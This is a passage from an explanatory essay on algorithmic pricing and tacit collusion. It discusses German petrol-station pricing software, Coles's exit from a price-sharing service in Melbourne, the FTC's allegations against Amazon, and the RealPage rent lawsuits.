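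The researchers therefore inferred adoption from behaviour. In an early version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, mostly in mid-2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary with the same title, describe a later version that replaced the size of price changes with reactions to oil prices and local weather. About 20 per cent qualified under that test.

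Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest, for example by having better managers. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office can subsidise software for all its stations regardless of conditions at any one station. This correction works less well if head offices changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

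The early version reports these changes in margins, meaning the retail price minus the wholesale price:

| Stations in the postcode | Who adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | +3.2 cents a litre (about 38%) |

In the later version, margins rose by almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations when all of them adopted the software. The result for stations without a local competitor suggests that the software didn't raise margins merely by forecasting demand better.

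Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. If so, they learned from far fewer price changes than the simulated Q-learners did, since even ten changes a day would make only 3,650 in a year. Clark and Ershov note that commercial programs first train on past data, which could explain the speed. But the delay could also have a human cause, such as managers slowly coming to trust the software.

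After both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to a rise. The simulated agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cut their prices after rises, so the German pattern looks more like a response specifically to undercutting. However, a keen competitor would also match cuts quickly, and without the rise in margins it would be hard to tell this response from ordinary competition.

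Markets where only one station adopted the software can't show whether margins would fall back if one of two adopters dropped it, because high prices never formed in those markets. Where both stations have used the software for years, a station that drops it still faces a rival whose program has learned to charge high prices, and its own manager knows that customers will pay them.

The method for finding adopters isn't designed to find exits either, since it keeps only the sharpest break in each pricing habit. Dropping the software also differs from retraining it, because a retrained program could still watch its rival constantly and react at once, which a human manager couldn't.

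### An Australian retailer that lost sight of its rivals

Petrol prices in Melbourne move in cycles. Over a few days, the large retailers all raise their prices by around 15 per cent. They then undercut one another for several weeks until their margins are close to zero.

Until 2016, the five largest retailers (BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven) subscribed to Informed Sources, a service that showed them the prices at one another's stations every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers couldn't see this data. In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleged that the service made it easier for the retailers to coordinate their prices. The parties settled in December 2015, and Coles left the service the following April. The ACCC's chair called Coles's departure "an extremely positive step towards increasing competition".

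Margins rose instead. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) compared daily prices at Melbourne stations before and after Coles left, using data from May 2015 to December 2017. Coles's average margin over the cycle rose by 5.9 cents a litre and its rivals' by 3.4 cents, an increase of very roughly half for each. At the bottom of the cycle, Coles kept a margin of about 5.5 cents instead of cutting it to zero. The change lasted through 2018. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) also conclude in the published version that competition softened.

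Coles's rivals could still see most of its prices after the settlement because Informed Sources had people collect them by hand, which the ACCC seems not to have expected. Informed Sources covered 75 Coles stations this way on the day Coles stopped sending its prices, and 98 by mid-June. Coles probably had no comparable view of its rivals' prices. It began to change its own prices much less often, while its rivals changed theirs as often as before but in smaller steps.

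Byrne and colleagues argue that being slow to react helped Coles keep its prices high. Their model has two sellers at opposite ends of a road, each with unit cost $c$, and drivers who prefer the nearer one. If $t$ measures how much drivers dislike travelling, a seller's best price against a rival that charges $p$ is

$$\frac{p + t + c}{2}.$$

When both sellers choose at the same time, each ends up with a margin of $t$. If one has to choose first and the other can respond, the slower seller knows that its rival will match half of any increase. It therefore chooses a margin of $1.5t$, and the rival chooses $1.25t$. Neither seller has to threaten the other. The model's predictions, taking $t$ as 8 cents, are fairly close to what happened:

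| Change | Slower seller in the model | Coles | Faster seller in the model | Coles's rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, cents a litre | +4 | +5.9 | +2 | +3.4 |
| Market share | −25% | −33% | +25% | +45% on average |
| Profit | +13% | +4% | +56% | +38% to +77% |

The last two rows are less certain than the first because the market shares come from a survey with fewer than 200 respondents in Melbourne each year, and the profit estimates depend partly on those shares.

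Other causes could have contributed to the rise. Byrne and colleagues found no mergers or oil-price shocks in the period that would explain it, and their margins already subtract the wholesale price. But Coles's prices pulled away from its rivals' in March 2016, the month before its contract ended. The researchers suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data before it had to stop supplying its own. It might also have chosen a new pricing strategy around the same time. Prices in Sydney changed in a similar way, but Coles left the service there too, so the similarity doesn't show which explanation is right.

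In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, hiding a rival's past prices from one seller lowered prices instead. But those sellers had no established convention, while Coles and its rivals had followed the same cycle for years. The German markets with one adopter also had a fast seller and a slow one, yet their margins didn't rise. A slow seller may therefore need to be large, or its rivals may need to know that it is slow, for its slowness to raise prices.

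By the standards set out at the start, Coles's change in behaviour lasted and the retailers abandoned their old pricing pattern, but drivers paid more. Unlike a seller that gives up high prices, Coles had little reason to undo the change, because its own profit rose slightly.

### Why removing two retailers might have worked

The settlement also failed to stop the retailers from raising prices together. A retailer that raises its price first loses customers until the others follow, so each would rather wait for someone else. The ACCC hoped that with less information, more attempts to lead a price rise would fail.

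In *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) found that Coles began to lead the price increases instead. Before it left the service, 19 per cent of its stations raised their prices the day before the market peaked and 58 per cent on the day of the peak. After it left, 41 per cent raised them the day before and 22 per cent on the day. The rivals' timing hardly changed. Coles could no longer react quickly to a leader, but it could raise its prices first and rely on its rivals to notice.

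In theory, removing two retailers could have stopped this. Suppose each retailer earns 2 a day when all prices are low and 4 when all have been raised. If only some retailers raise their prices, those that do earn 0 and those that don't earn 3. If two retailers can't see each other's prices and each thinks the other is equally likely to raise its price or wait, raising earns an average of 2 and waiting earns 2.5. Both therefore wait, although both would earn more if they raised their prices together.

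If going first cost less, so that a retailer raising its price alone earned 1.5 instead of 0, raising would earn 2.75 on average and both retailers would do it. Byrne and colleagues think going first is costly in petrol retailing because drivers readily switch stations for a lower price. But raising prices together is an equilibrium even when the cost is high. The prediction that increases would stop depends on the assumption that retailers choose the less risky option, and the settlement didn't test that assumption.

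### The allegations against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023. According to the complaint, which GeekWire quotes, Amazon used an algorithm to respond to rival stores' discounts so that discounting would lower those stores' margins without increasing their sales. The FTC says the aim was to discourage rivals from competing on price at all.

If this is true, a rival store that retrained its own program to offer discounts would lose money and probably go back to higher prices. The FTC also alleges that Amazon penalised independent sellers on its site who charged less elsewhere. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, Amazon removed these sellers' offers from the Buy Box, the part of a product page where most purchases are made. A seller's program could learn from such penalties to avoid discounts, even if no competing seller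 reacted.

Amazon denies the claims and says its prices merely match those of its rivals, according to the ABA Journal. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had mistaken "common retail practices" for anticompetitive conduct and had shown no harm to consumers.

Price records alone may not settle this dispute. When Amazon matches a discount, its customers pay less that day, whether Amazon means to compete or to deter rivals from discounting. The alleged harm comes from discounts that rivals never offered, which don't appear in any price record. The same difficulty arises when simulated agents respond to a forced price cut, but researchers can at least calculate what other deviations would have earned in the simulation.

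A separate program, Project Nessie, might be better evidence. The FTC alleges that Amazon used it to raise prices on its own site and, indirectly, on others. In 2018 alone, it set prices for items that shoppers viewed more than 400 million times, according to the complaint. But Fortune (2023) reported that, according to Amazon's spokesperson, the program was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and Amazon scrapped it years ago because it didn't work as intended.

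The FTC also says Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. If rival stores kept their prices high after Amazon switched it off, that would suggest high prices can outlast the program that started them. If rivals lowered their prices, changing one firm's program may have been enough to end the pattern. But Amazon chose the dates, so seasonal demand or Amazon's other plans could explain part of any difference in prices between the periods when Nessie was on and off.

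The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Judge John Chun let the case proceed in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He will decide the case without a jury, in a trial scheduled for 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Both sides answered each other's main pretrial motions on 25 November 2026, and their replies are due on 23 December. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides disagree about whether to keep the March date.

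In a similar case brought by California, Amazon argues that Walmart, Target and Costco make their own pricing decisions, according to MLex's *Amazon moves for judgment against California's competition claims* (2026). If so, a change in Amazon's pricing might do little to lower prices at other stores.

### When many firms use the same program

Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords. The plaintiffs claim that landlords used the software to coordinate on higher rents. These allegations concern many landlords using the same software, and they don't show what happens when one landlord stops using it.

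If one landlord dropped such software, the others could go on using it. But if the software company retrained the program, the change could reach all its customers at once, and might end a convention that no single customer could end by leaving.

The same could be true of German petrol. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations there adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Assad and colleagues couldn't observe which program each station used, so they couldn't tell whether the higher margins arose among stations using different programs or copies of the same one.
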